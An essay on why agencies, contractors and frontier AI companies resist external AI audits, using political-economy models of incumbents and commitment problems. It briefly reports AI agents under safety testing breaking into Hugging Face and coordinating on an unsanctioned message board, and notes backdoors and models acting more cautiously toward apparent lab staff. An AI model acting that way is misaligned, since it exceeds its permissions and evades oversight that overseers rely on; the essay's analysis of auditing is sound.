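# Why those who benefit from existing arrangements resist external audits of AI

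## What an external audit of AI examines and whom it exposes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was safety-testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI then let in three outside researchers for six days, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work, about 1,200 agents, each running in its own sealed-off computing environment, had been using an unsanctioned message board.

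The evidence for this was in records that OpenAI held, so nobody could have learned it by questioning a chatbot. Security agencies, their contractors and the companies that build the most capable AI all hold records of this kind. These organizations often turn outside examiners away or set conditions on what the examiners may do, and people disagree about why.

An external audit of AI examines a system and the organisation that runs it against stated claims or standards, and is done by people who do not answer to that organisation. The Hugging Face investigation met only part of that definition. The researchers were outsiders, but they set out to understand what the agents had done, not to hold OpenAI to a standard. Full audits of frontier companies (those at or near the highest capability of the time) are rarer still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses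 a similar definition and adds that the auditor needs deep access to non-public information. It stated in January 2026 that auditing in this sense did not yet exist.

### Audits and the checks that resemble them

An organisation's own staff conduct an internal audit. They may work separately from the teams that build the product, and they usually see more than an outside auditor would, but the organisation pays them and can dismiss them. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) places assessments on a spectrum from internal review to adversarial outside audit and argues that each approach involves a trade-off between access and credibility.

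An evaluation measures a property of a system, such as how often a model writes working attack code on request. An outside evaluator may have no authority to ask why the company released the model after seeing the result. An audit may use evaluations as evidence, but it also includes a judgement of the organisation.

Certification is a statement that a product or management process meets a published standard. It may rest on an audit, and it is only as useful as the standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that existing international standards for AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, mainly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose AI. A company could legitimately earn a certificate under them while the public still knew little about its newest model.

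Government inspection rests on legal power, whereas a private auditor usually has only a contract. Testing by a state body is therefore not always inspection. The British and American government institutes for AI testing have examined models before release, but according to Brundage and colleagues, the depth of outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. They want private auditors under public supervision, while Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that government should make audits compulsory and oversee the auditing profession. A government inspector is plainly an outsider to a company, but one who reports to the head of the security agency under inspection is closer to an internal auditor.

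The scope of an audit matters as much as the choice of auditor. Brundage and colleagues insist that an audit cover the whole company: its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They want this scope because a developer keeps many versions of a model at once, with different guardrails. Some are for research, and others are for a single customer, perhaps a government agency. An auditor who examined only the public chatbot could correctly report that it is well controlled without learning anything about the version the agency uses.

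### What each kind of access can show

The usual vocabulary for audits comes from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear under ordinary testing, but it is a poor way to find rare failures, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the auditor tests only those that come to mind. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by an unusual trigger, will go unnoticed unless someone happens to try that trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

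A model's answers can depend on who it is told is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they were told they were talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when told that the person worked at an AI laboratory. If that holds for auditors too, an audit that relies only on querying the model partly measures how it behaves towards auditors.

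White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. It also lets the auditor train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. Suppose a model declines every request for help with a nerve agent. The training may have removed the knowledge, or it may only have taught the model to decline, and queries may never settle which. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can train away the refusals and see whether it then provides the help, which matters a good deal if someone might steal the weights. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives a partial view, such as the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words.

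A model's weights, however, cannot show who overrode a warning or whether the company is running another model that it never mentioned. For that an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add decision logs, board minutes and interviews with staff. For example, a company's policy might forbid releasing a model until it passes a safety test, and its engineers might run the test several times and file only the one favourable result. The released model may behave well whenever an auditor queries it, and its internals may look ordinary, so only the test logs, or an engineer willing to talk about them, would reveal the failed runs.

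The Decoder reports that METR, the non-profit evaluator that employs two of the three investigators in the Hugging Face case, wants outside researchers to examine whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs that had rewarded it. Researchers would need the training records to answer this.

Documents alone may not help much either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders have overlooked, says Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Auditors are also short of time. The three investigators at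 OpenAI had so much material that they handed much of the reading to AI agents, whose analyses were often wrong or missing key details, by Greenblatt's own account in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Even auditors with generous access can miss things. Those who sample records assume that the sample is representative, and Brundage and colleagues concede that audits at the lower two of their four "AI Assurance Levels" can catch sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a sustained effort to deceive. Most evaluators have far less access than that. At the start of 2026, the typical evaluator had black-box access for a few weeks at most, and often for only days.

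### Who has something to lose

Here, an incumbent is an actor that gains power, income or freedom of action from existing arrangements. Its exposure is anything an audit could reveal that would make it lose money, office, legal immunity or secrecy.

Existing arrangements leave security agencies free to choose whom to watch and how, and few outsiders have the standing to question them. If an agency uses an AI system to pick out travellers for surveillance, an audit could show how often it picks the wrong people, whether the law allowed its use and which official approved it. Officials have a personal stake in hiding those facts. But the audit could also show a hostile intelligence service which travellers the system tends to miss, and the public has a stake in keeping that secret.

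Contractors gain income and also benefit from knowing more about the product than the customer does, since a customer who cannot examine a system finds it hard to replace the supplier. An audit could show that the system performs worse than the sales documents claimed, or reveal its design to a rival. Many contractors also build on a model that another company trained. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a contractor is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. The contractor may be unable to authorize that second audit.

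Frontier companies gain revenue and a lead over competitors, and for now they also greatly influence when outsiders assess them, on what questions and with what publicity. An audit could expose safety policies that staff did not follow, risky models in internal use and weak protection of the weights. Companies also face legal risk. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are allegations, and an auditor's file could help either side in such a case. Brundage and colleagues note that a favourable audit may help clear a company that behaved responsibly. However, a company may not know beforehand whether an audit would help or hurt it.

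The groups overlap. A frontier company that prepares a special version of its model for an intelligence service is also a contractor, and the company and the service can each cite the other's secrets as a reason to refuse an audit.

### Why a change of government or technology raises the stakes

How much an audit exposes people depends on who is asking and what standard they apply, and both can change after the conduct is over. For example, the agency with the traveller-screening system might rely on a secret legal opinion from the government's own lawyers. While that government is in office, an auditor's finding that the system ranks people by religion might lead to a quiet correction. A new government can withdraw the opinion, declassify the finding and ask who signed the order. The same finding may then end careers. But the new ministers may also find the system useful, and they would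 then benefit from the existing arrangement themselves.

Technology can change the standard without any election. Tests that look adequate for a model that answers questions may look reckless once people know what agents can do with the same abilities. In many industries the standard changed after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. AI has no settled standard yet, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the lack of consensus. A company that submits to an audit today therefore creates a written record of what it knew and when, without being sure what a court or regulator will later count as negligence.

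### Four responses that people call resistance

The most direct way to resist an audit is to refuse it. Where audits are voluntary, companies seldom refuse in writing, because they can avoid one without explanation by never inviting an auditor.

Another way to resist an audit is to narrow its scope. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. In a milder case, Greenblatt notes, OpenAI defined the Hugging Face incident as running from 7 to 13 July. Any inquiry needs limits, but they become a problem when the party under examination sets them to include only what it is willing to show.

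An organisation can also give an auditor full access and still control what gets published. Editorial control is the power to approve, change or withhold what an evaluator publishes, and it differs from the right to correct a mistake. Financial Express' opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* draws the line sensibly: the company may dispute errors, supply evidence and identify details that would help an attacker, while the evaluator decides what to conclude. Wijk and colleagues state at the front of their report that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, which gives readers at least some basis for judging the company's influence on the report.

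Finally, the organisation may choose the auditor or individual members of the audit team. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can do this in many cases under the agreements it announced in November 2026. This can influence an audit even without bribery, because an auditor who hopes for another contract, or just for continued access, has a reason to please the organisation.

These are worth distinguishing because an organisation can concede one and refuse another. A company might open its code but vet every sentence of the report, while an agency might allow blunt publication about only a very small part of its work. Both have conceded something real, and calling both "resistance" obscures what each is protecting.

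### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

A company that declines to give auditors its model's weights may fear theft. That fear is reasonable, because Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have lost research secrets to thieves, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Or the company may fear that fine-tuning will uncover an ability it has told the public the model lacks. It would give the same explanation in either case, so an outsider couldn't tell which fear was behind the refusal.

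How much we can infer from a refusal to be audited depends on how often those with nothing to hide also refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten agencies would refuse an audit whether or not they had something to hide, because they all have sources to protect. An agency's refusal would then be no evidence that it is hiding something. If nine in ten companies with something to hide would refuse, but only three in ten of the others would, a company's refusal would triple the odds that it is hiding something.

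A company's refusal is more informative when the auditor has offered terms that answer its stated objection. Under managed access, rules let an inspector check one question while other sensitive information stays hidden. Casper and colleagues describe a version for AI models in which auditors can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights. A company worried only about copying should find that easier to accept, and if it still refuses, it should give a different reason. A cautious security team could honestly doubt that the protection would hold, because trials of secure computing environments in which neither side sees the other's secrets have so far covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

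Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access "without adequate justification". They also want a fair process for settling disputes, since someone has to decide what is adequate. An arbitrator bound to confidentiality could probably judge a company's justification. But when the system is classified, the people cleared to hear the justification may well work for the agency offering it.

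## The view that incumbents refuse audits to keep their position

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that people in power block useful changes when they fear losing that power. It applies this argument to resistance to railways and factories in nineteenth-century Europe, and rejects the explanation that the resisters were protecting their money. The simplest explanation for refusing an AI audit is likewise that it would cost the organisation money. The paper does not discuss audits, so its relevance here depends on whether the argument also applies to AI.

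### Losing income and losing power

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway track, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km. The Habsburg empire had 1,357 km and the Russian empire, despite its size, had 501 km. One explanation for such delays is that people who lose income from a new technology block it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the economic-losers hypothesis and raise two objections to it.

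Acemoglu and Robinson expect resistance to major changes from "political losers", meaning people who hold power and fear losing it. People who stood to lose income have seldom managed to stop such changes. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, tried and failed. A group strong enough to keep a new technology out should also be strong enough to let it in and tax the profits, which could leave the group richer than before. It would block the technology only if the change might also take away its power to tax.

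Their model has a monopolist that also runs the government. A rival has a better technology, and the monopolist can pay a cost C to keep the rival out. If it does, it keeps its profit, Π, and stays in government with probability q. If it lets the rival in, it loses that profit and stays in government with probability s, which is no higher than q. Governing brings in a tax T from the citizens and, if the rival is in business, a further tax F on the rival's sales. The monopolist blocks the rival when

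(q − s)T + Π − sF > C

Here (q − s)T is the tax income that the monopolist puts at risk by letting the rival in, and sF is what it can expect to collect from the rival. Suppose q and s both equal 1, so that the monopolist keeps control of government either way. If the new technology is a large enough improvement, F is larger than Π, and the monopolist lets the rival in even though this destroys its own business.

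### How fear of replacement leads a ruler to block change

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, extended the idea to a model that runs over many periods. The players are a ruler, the citizens and a supply of would-be rulers. The ruler lives off taxes on what the citizens produce and gets nothing after losing office. Each period has the same order of moves:

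1. The country starts with a certain level of technology.
2. The ruler decides whether to adopt an improvement, which would multiply output by α, a number above 1.
3. Chance settles how costly it would be to replace the ruler.
4. The citizens decide whether to do so.
5. If there is a new ruler, that ruler decides whether to adopt the improvement (and in the model always does).
6. Whoever is now in power sets the tax.

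"Technology" here includes institutions such as courts and property rights, so a ruler who refuses a legal reform is blocking change just as one who refuses a railway is.

Citizens like higher output, which gives them a reason to keep a ruler who adopts the improvement. But the change may also make the ruler easier to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that new industries may enrich the ruler's competitors, unrest may break out in regions where the ruler had not thought to post troops, or a ruler who rose to power under the old conditions may be badly suited to the new ones. The political replacement effect is the resulting reluctance of power-holders to accept a change that makes their replacement more likely, even if it benefits society.

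Whether the ruler blocks a change also depends on two other numbers. The first, μ, measures how well protected the ruler is after adopting the change. A ruler who refuses it has protection of γμ, where γ is at least 1, so a larger γ means that the change destroys more protection. The ruler's chance of staying in power is ½ + μ after adopting the change and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing it, with both limited to the range 0 to 1. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens who are denied the change can get it by replacing the ruler. The ruler blocks the change when α times the chance of staying after adopting it is smaller than the chance of staying after refusing it.

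For illustration, suppose the improvement raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and γ is 3.

- With μ at 0, competition is fierce. The ruler has a 50% chance of staying after adopting the improvement and 40% after refusing it, so the ruler adopts it.
- With μ at 0.2, the ruler has a 70% chance of staying after adopting and is certain to stay after refusing. A tenth more output doesn't make up for that risk, and the ruler blocks the change.
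- With μ at 0.5, the ruler is certain to stay either way and might as well collect the extra tax.

The paper's main result is that rulers are most likely to block a change when it would endanger their power and they face too little competition to suffer for refusing it. Rulers who are very secure, or who face strong competition, tend to allow the change.

Acemoglu and Robinson also find that blocking is more likely when office brings large rewards that don't grow with technology, such as income from land worked by serfs. It is less likely when the workforce is well educated, because the gains from industry are then larger. A foreign threat also makes blocking less likely in the model, since a country that falls behind is easier to invade, and its ruler would lose everything in an invasion.

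### What the railways can show

Britain's landowners controlled its politics at the start of industrialisation and did not try to stop it, though it eventually hurt them as real rents and land prices fell from the 1870s. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the landowners were secure enough not to resist, because the House of Lords protected their interests into the twentieth century and many aristocrats had money in trade as well as land. The long fight over who could vote was more about how to share the gains than about whether to industrialise.

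In Germany, the Junkers, the landed aristocracy of Prussia, opposed factories in the east during the first half of the nineteenth century because they feared that factory workers would turn to socialism. After the revolutions of 1848 they formed an alliance with the industrialists that secured the Junkers' power. They later used that power to win protection for their farm produce, and Germany industrialised quickly.

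*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002, working-paper version) treats the United States as an example of strong political competition. On the eve of independence, between 50% and 80% of white men in the colonies could vote, compared with 10% to 15% of men in Britain. After independence, the constitution limited what politicians could take from office and parties competed hard for votes, so a politician who slowed economic growth could expect to lose an election.

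In Russia, by contrast, the tsar had great power and good reason to fear losing it. Nicholas I came to the throne in 1825, around the time of an attempted coup, and his government deliberately held back industry. His finance minister complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". The policy changed only after Russia lost the Crimean War. Rapid industrialisation followed, then strikes, and then the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears had some basis. In Austria, Emperor Francis refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the first line was built only after he died in 1835. His successors did not vigorously promote industry until after the revolution of 1848.

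These cases are good evidence that some rulers opposed railways out of political fear, because the rulers and their officials said so. They are much weaker evidence that the ruler's security explains why some countries industrialised before others, because the five countries differ in many ways. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call their interpretations "necessarily speculative". Germany is perhaps the most useful case, since the same landed class changed its attitude as its position changed. But Britain and France were also pulling ahead at the time, which may have frightened the Prussians into reform. Similarly, Acemoglu and Robinson treat the Crimean defeat both as a foreign threat and as a blow to the tsar's position at home, and either could explain the change of policy.

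This explanation can also become circular. The Ottoman sultans look like entrenched rulers who should have had little to fear from reform, yet reform repeatedly failed. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the sultans were insecure, and the fate of Selim III gives them some support. He tried to modernise the army and the state, and in 1807 the groups he threatened deposed him. But if we look for insecurity only after a ruler has blocked something, we will nearly always find some.

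Leonida, Patti and Navarra (2012), in *Testing the political replacement effect*, tested the theory more broadly, using data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005 to examine how the extent of market-oriented reform varied with political competition. They report strong support for the theory, which predicts that reform does not simply rise or fall as competition grows. However, they studied governments' decisions to open markets, so their findings are only indirect evidence about whether an agency would open its files.

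### An illustration with an audit

A much simpler version of the condition is enough to show how the argument would apply to an audit. Let R be the value of an incumbent's position and B the extra value that an audit would bring if the incumbent keeps that position, for example because customers trust it more. Let p0 be the chance of keeping the position without the audit and p1 the chance with it. An incumbent that cares only about this accepts the audit if

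p1(R + B) ≥ p0R

The table sets R at 100 and B at 15 for three imaginary incumbents.

| Incumbent | p0 | p1 | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.98 | 0.96 | 98 | 110.4 | Accepts |
| Contested | 0.50 | 0.48 | 50 | 55.2 | Accepts |
| Threatened | 0.90 | 0.60 | 90 | 69 | Refuses |

The threatened incumbent is more likely to survive than the contested one, both before and after the audit. It refuses because the audit would reduce its chance of survival so much, and B would have to rise from 15 to 50 for it to accept. With the numbers in the table, an incumbent accepts any audit that leaves it at least 87% of its original chance of survival.

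So competition alone doesn't guarantee that an incumbent will accept an audit. If the audit cut the contested incumbent's chances from 0.50 to 0.40, accepting would be worth 46 and it would refuse too. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers under strong competition accept change because refusing is itself dangerous for them. A company would face a similar danger if customers left when it turned auditors away, which would lower p0.

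The value of the position also matters. If R were 400 and B still 15, the contested incumbent would compare 200 for refusing with 199.2 for accepting, so it would narrowly refuse an audit that it had accepted when the position was worth less. A frontier company whose lead is worth hundreds of billions of dollars might therefore refuse an audit over a small risk to that lead.

### Why a few companies can outweigh a large public

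An incumbent that wants to block an audit may be unable to, particularly if a legislature is considering making audits compulsory. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why small groups often get their way in such contests. People who share an interest don't automatically act on it, because each would rather let the others do the work.

Olson (2008), in the dictionary article *collective action*, shows how the problem grows with the size of the group. If a law would benefit two large firms equally, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, and the two can bargain over how to split the cost. But if the law would benefit a million people equally, each gets only a millionth of the benefit, whether or not they helped. Large groups therefore tend to need what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward individuals who contribute or penalise those who don't. Some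 trade unions make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members insurance and referrals. Consumers and the unemployed mostly have nothing comparable. Olson concludes that collective action tends to favour groups that are already well placed.

Suppose an audit law would cost three AI companies $20 million each and would be worth $2 to each of 100 million people. Its benefits would total $200 million and its costs $60 million. But each company would have a reason to spend millions of dollars fighting it, and hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a gain of $2.

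We can infer from Olson's argument who is likely to organise, but not which side they will take. Three large companies could organise just as easily in favour of an audit law, for instance if they could afford to comply and their smaller competitors could not. The public may also have well-organised allies, such as an insurer that covers a company's losses or a bank that runs its business on the company's model. Either could lose a lot of money because of a problem that an auditor would have found.

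A company can refuse a voluntary audit without lobbying, so Olson's point is more useful for explaining why audits remain voluntary than why any one company refuses.

### Testing the argument's premises on AI

Acemoglu and Robinson dismiss lost income as a motive because a ruler who stays in power can tax whoever gains from the change. If an audit report drives a frontier company's customers to a competitor, the company can't collect a share of the competitor's revenue. The economic-losers hypothesis, which Acemoglu and Robinson rejected for rulers, may therefore describe companies rather well. The prospect of lost sales may be enough to make a company resist an audit, even if it doesn't fear for its political influence.

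Security agencies are closer to the original model, because they exercise state power. But the ruler in the model is one person, whereas an agency or company is made up of many people with different things to lose, so what matters is how an audit would affect the decision-makers' own chances of keeping their positions. An audit might end the career of the official who approved an unlawful use of a system, yet leave the agency itself in better shape. An engineer who had warned against the system might welcome the audit. If the official also decides whether to admit the auditors, the agency may refuse an audit that would have benefited it.

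A bigger difficulty is that the ruler in the model makes a single choice about both technology and institutions, either accepting progress or blocking it. Frontier companies do not fit this, because they promote the new technology as fast as they can and may oppose only the institution that would check it. They resemble nineteenth-century factory owners at least as much as the landlords.

Acemoglu and Robinson's history also includes rulers who wanted modern industry without giving up control. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's leaders began industrialising the country. But they also adopted a constitution on the Prussian model that kept power with a small group, and left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government. Something similar could be true of an AI company, but then the replacement effect would have to apply to the audit alone, and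 the evidence about rulers who kept out railways would support the view only indirectly.

The model also rests on the assumption that the change is good for society. A planner who cared only about output would always adopt it, so every refusal is a loss. But some audits could do more harm than good, such as one that exposed a counter-terrorism system's blind spots or led to the theft of an AI model's weights. An official who refuses an audit to save his own job may therefore happen to protect the public, so his motive doesn't determine whether the refusal is harmful.

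Competition may work differently too. The citizens in the model can see how well off they are and punish a ruler who holds them back. Customers of an AI company can see whether its model writes good code, but they usually can't see whether the company followed its own safety policy. If customers reward only speed and quality, stronger competition gives the company no reason to accept an audit and may give it a reason to avoid one as a distraction. Competition should help mainly where buyers ask for an audit and go elsewhere if they don't get one.

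External rivalry could even make an incumbent less willing to accept an audit. In the model, a foreign threat makes a ruler more willing to accept new technology because the technology makes the country stronger. An audit may instead take up engineers' time or delay a release. Suppose the contested incumbent from the table must also stay ahead of a foreign rival to keep its position. If its chance of staying ahead is 0.90 without the audit and 0.80 with it, refusing is worth 45 and accepting about 44, so it refuses an audit that it would have accepted without the rival.

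An audit could also help a company against a rival, since auditors might find a weak point in its security before a thief does. If the audit raised the chance of staying ahead from 0.80 to 0.90, accepting would be worth about 50 and refusing 40. When a company says it can't accept an audit because of foreign competition, the strength of that objection depends partly on how much the audit would slow it down, and an audit of last year's records should cause very little delay.

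A last difference is that nobody in the model has anything to hide. Rulers block change because it is destabilizing, and an honest ruler has as much reason to fear it as a corrupt one. Similarly, an agency with nothing to hide might refuse an audit because its leaders can't predict who will use the findings against them.

### Evidence that would count against this view

This view is easy to make unfalsifiable, because accepting an audit can also be explained as a way for an incumbent to protect its position. OpenAI let in outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, when its reputation was at risk. That seems to count against the view, which implies that a threatened incumbent is unlikely to accept scrutiny. But refusing may by then have been more damaging to OpenAI than the investigation, in which case its decision fits the view. We can't tell which is right without an estimate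 of how much damage refusing would have done, made before anyone knew the decision.

A fair test would therefore measure an incumbent's security first and then look at its response to auditors. For a contractor, the measures could be the time left on its contract and the number of suppliers able to replace it. For an agency's leaders, they could be the length of their terms and the likelihood of a change of government. If secure incumbents refused the same audits as often and for as long as insecure ones, the theory's prediction would be wrong.

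If the theory is right, resistance should also grow as an election or contract renewal approaches and ease afterward. Officials who have decided to retire should mind audits less than colleagues who hope for promotion, although they may still worry about prosecution or their reputation. If neither timing nor career plans made a difference, another explanation would be more likely.

The most direct evidence would come from changing the terms of an audit. Suppose an agency says it refuses audits to protect its sources. An outside body could offer inspectors who never see the sources but can still publish a finding that might lead to the director's dismissal. If such agencies generally accepted, they were probably telling the truth about their reasons, and the theory would not explain some of the cases that had seemed to fit it best. If they refused that offer but accepted inspectors who could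 see everything and publish nothing, it would be hard to believe that protecting sources had been their main concern.

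## The view that incumbents refuse because promises about findings cannot be trusted

An agency that has misused an AI system might still agree to an audit if the government promised not to prosecute anyone over the findings. Both sides could gain, since the public would learn what had happened and the officials would stay out of prison. But the officials would have to hand over the evidence first, and the government, or the one that replaced it, could then break the promise and use that evidence to prosecute them. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side can't bind itself to keep its promise.

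### Why political bargains are hard to enforce

Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, uses the problem of untrustworthy promises to explain why societies keep policies that make them poorer. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient arrangement, regardless of who starts with the legal rights. Suppose a ruler's monopoly earns him 30 and costs the citizens 100. They could pay him 50 to abolish it, and both sides would be better off.

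Acemoglu argues that such deals fail because no court can enforce them against whoever controls the state. If the ruler abolishes the monopoly but stays in power, he can take the 50 and then restore the monopoly. If he gives up power first, the citizens no longer have a reason to pay him. The monopoly can therefore survive even if everyone understands the harm it does.

*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment that gives this view some support. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant shifting power from one player to another. However, only large improvements in the ability to commit made a significant difference. If the same is true of audits, a vague assurance from a regulator won't persuade many incumbents, though the players in the experiment did not face penalties as serious as prison.

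### How much an incumbent must trust the promise

Suppose an audit would bring an incumbent a benefit of 10. There is a 0.4 chance that the auditors find something damaging, and the incumbent loses 100 if anyone uses that finding against it. The government promises leniency, and the incumbent thinks the promise will hold with probability h. Accepting the audit is then worth

10 − 0.4 × (1 − h) × 100

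If the incumbent gains 10 when the promise about findings is kept, loses 30 when it is broken, and gets 0 by refusing, it accepts the audit only if h, the probability that the promise will be kept, is at least 0.75. At h = 0.7 it expects to lose 2, so it refuses an audit that both sides would want if the promise were perfectly reliable.

The more likely an audit is to produce a damaging finding, the more an incumbent must trust the promise of leniency before accepting. Leniency therefore matters most for the organisations that auditors have most reason to examine. If the chance of a damaging finding were 0.1, the incumbent could accept without any promise, but if it were 0.8, the incumbent's trust in the promise, h, would have to be at least 0.875.

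A promise also has to last as long as the evidence does. If each year there is a 5% chance that some new official breaks it, its chance of surviving five years is about 77%, and its chance of surviving six is below the 75% that our incumbent needs.

Even if prosecutors promise not to prosecute, nobody can promise that voters or customers will ignore a finding, so an incumbent who refuses because of the political replacement effect would gain little from legal leniency. If incumbents accept audits once leniency is legally binding, distrust was probably the obstacle. If they still refuse, they may be more worried about losing their position.

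### Why communist rulers trusted their opponents

In 1989, communist rulers in several countries offered their opponents free elections in exchange for promises of amnesty. Nalepa (2010), in *Captured Commitments*, points out that this looks irrational, because no institution could enforce the promises. Once in power, the opposition could pass a lustration law, which vets public figures for links with the communist secret police and may ban them from office. Rulers who expected this should have refused to hold the elections.

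Nalepa's solution draws on a puzzle about a kidnapper. He has his ransom and would like to release his victim, but she could identify him to the police, and he has no reason to believe her promise of silence. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that she could give him evidence of a terrible crime of her own. He could then expose her if she went to the police, so he can safely let her go.

In East Central Europe, the evidence was in the secret police files. The police had recruited informers among the dissidents, so opening the files could disgrace the opposition as well as the old regime. Nalepa (2010), in *Skeletons in the Closet*, argues that this infiltration served as insurance for the outgoing rulers. An important part of the argument is that the opposition leaders, unlike the rulers, didn't know how many informers there were.

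Suppose a new government would gain 10 by opening the files if none of its leaders had been informers, but lose 20 if several had. If it thinks the two are equally likely, opening the files is worth −5 on average, so it leaves them closed. It does so even if none of its leaders were informers, because they can't be sure of one another.

### Why some countries opened the files years later

The same reasoning can explain why the insurance expired. Parties split and new ones entered parliament, often with members who had been too young to inform on anyone. If such a party put its risk of embarrassment at 5%, it would gain 8.5 from opening the files in the example. It could also use the files against older rivals.

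Nalepa also asks why some parliaments passed lustration laws while the communists' successor parties held a majority. She argues that these parties expected to lose the next election and feared a harsher law afterwards. By passing a mild law first, they could satisfy moderate legislators who might otherwise have voted for a severe one.

Czechoslovakia barred many former officials and informers from public posts in 1991. Poland waited until 1997, and its first law was mild. Candidates for political office had to declare whether they had knowingly worked with the secret police (Kaminski and Nalepa, 2004, *Judging Transitional Justice*). The state published any admissions, but those who admitted it could still hold office if voters accepted them. In 2006 Poland passed a much broader law, which Szczerbiak, in *Why did Poland adopt a radical lustration law in 2006?*, partly links to a wider argument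 that the country's democratisation was incomplete.

By then, private individuals had begun to release names. The journalist Bronisław Wildstein, who had never promised anyone an amnesty, obtained a list from the institute that held the files. Time reported that he shared it with colleagues and that someone then posted it online. An audited company faces a similar risk, because an auditor's employee could leak the file even if the regulator meant its promise.

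### How strong Nalepa's evidence is

Nalepa's book covers nine countries. According to its catalogue description, she interviewed politicians, used archives, and ran survey experiments in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. She concludes that fear of punishment had a clear effect on both sides, especially during the round-table talks on the terms of the transition. Nalepa reports that earlier scholars doubted this reasoning applied outside military regimes, because they thought single-party rulers lacked the force available to a junta.

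The hardest thing to establish is what opposition leaders believed in 1989 about informers in their own ranks. Interviews can help, but people who kept the files closed have a reason to describe their motives favorably. Leading Polish dissidents said that opening the files would needlessly destroy lives and careers, but someone who sincerely believed this would have acted the same way as someone who feared finding a friend's name in the files.

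The rulers may also have had less choice than they do in the model. Moscow was no longer willing to send troops to save them, so some might have agreed to elections even without trusting the opposition. *Determinants of Post-Communist Transitional Justice* (Stan 2014) also describes wide differences in how and when countries dealt with their past, which may be hard to explain with a theory based mainly on infiltration.

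Nalepa later helped develop another explanation. In *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, Nalepa and Sonin (2020) present a model in which a politician with nothing to hide may keep the files closed because voters suspect her opponent of having been an informer. Opening the files would force out an opponent who really was compromised, and she would then face a cleaner and stronger one. They report support for this in data from post-communist Europe.

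One Polish case fits the original theory well. Czesław Kiszczak, the interior minister who negotiated for the regime, kept secret police files at his home on Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the opposition movement Solidarity. Officials seized them in 2016, after Kiszczak's death. According to Cultures of History Forum's *The Bolek Affair*, Polish nationalists took the files as proof of a secret pact between dissidents and the security service. Wałęsa has denied being an informer, and Kiszczak's possession of the files doesn't show that he ever threatened to use them.

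Mutual exposure could protect incumbents from AI audits too. If ministers personally approved an agency's unlawful use of an AI system, the agency can be fairly confident that they won't prosecute it over an auditor's findings. But those ministers will also want the findings kept from the public, and whoever holds secret findings can use them for blackmail. In a review of Nalepa's later work, Juon writes that Nalepa expects a country's politicians to be less vulnerable to blackmail when secret collaborators are exposed.

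### Three reasons for giving up power

Political scientists have several explanations for why incumbents sometimes give up power voluntarily. In their 2000 article *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote to make a promise credible. An elite facing revolt could promise to share its wealth, but it would have little reason to keep the promise once the threat had passed. The vote gave people lasting control over taxes and spending, so they no longer had to trust the elite. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted reform to prevent the need for revolution.

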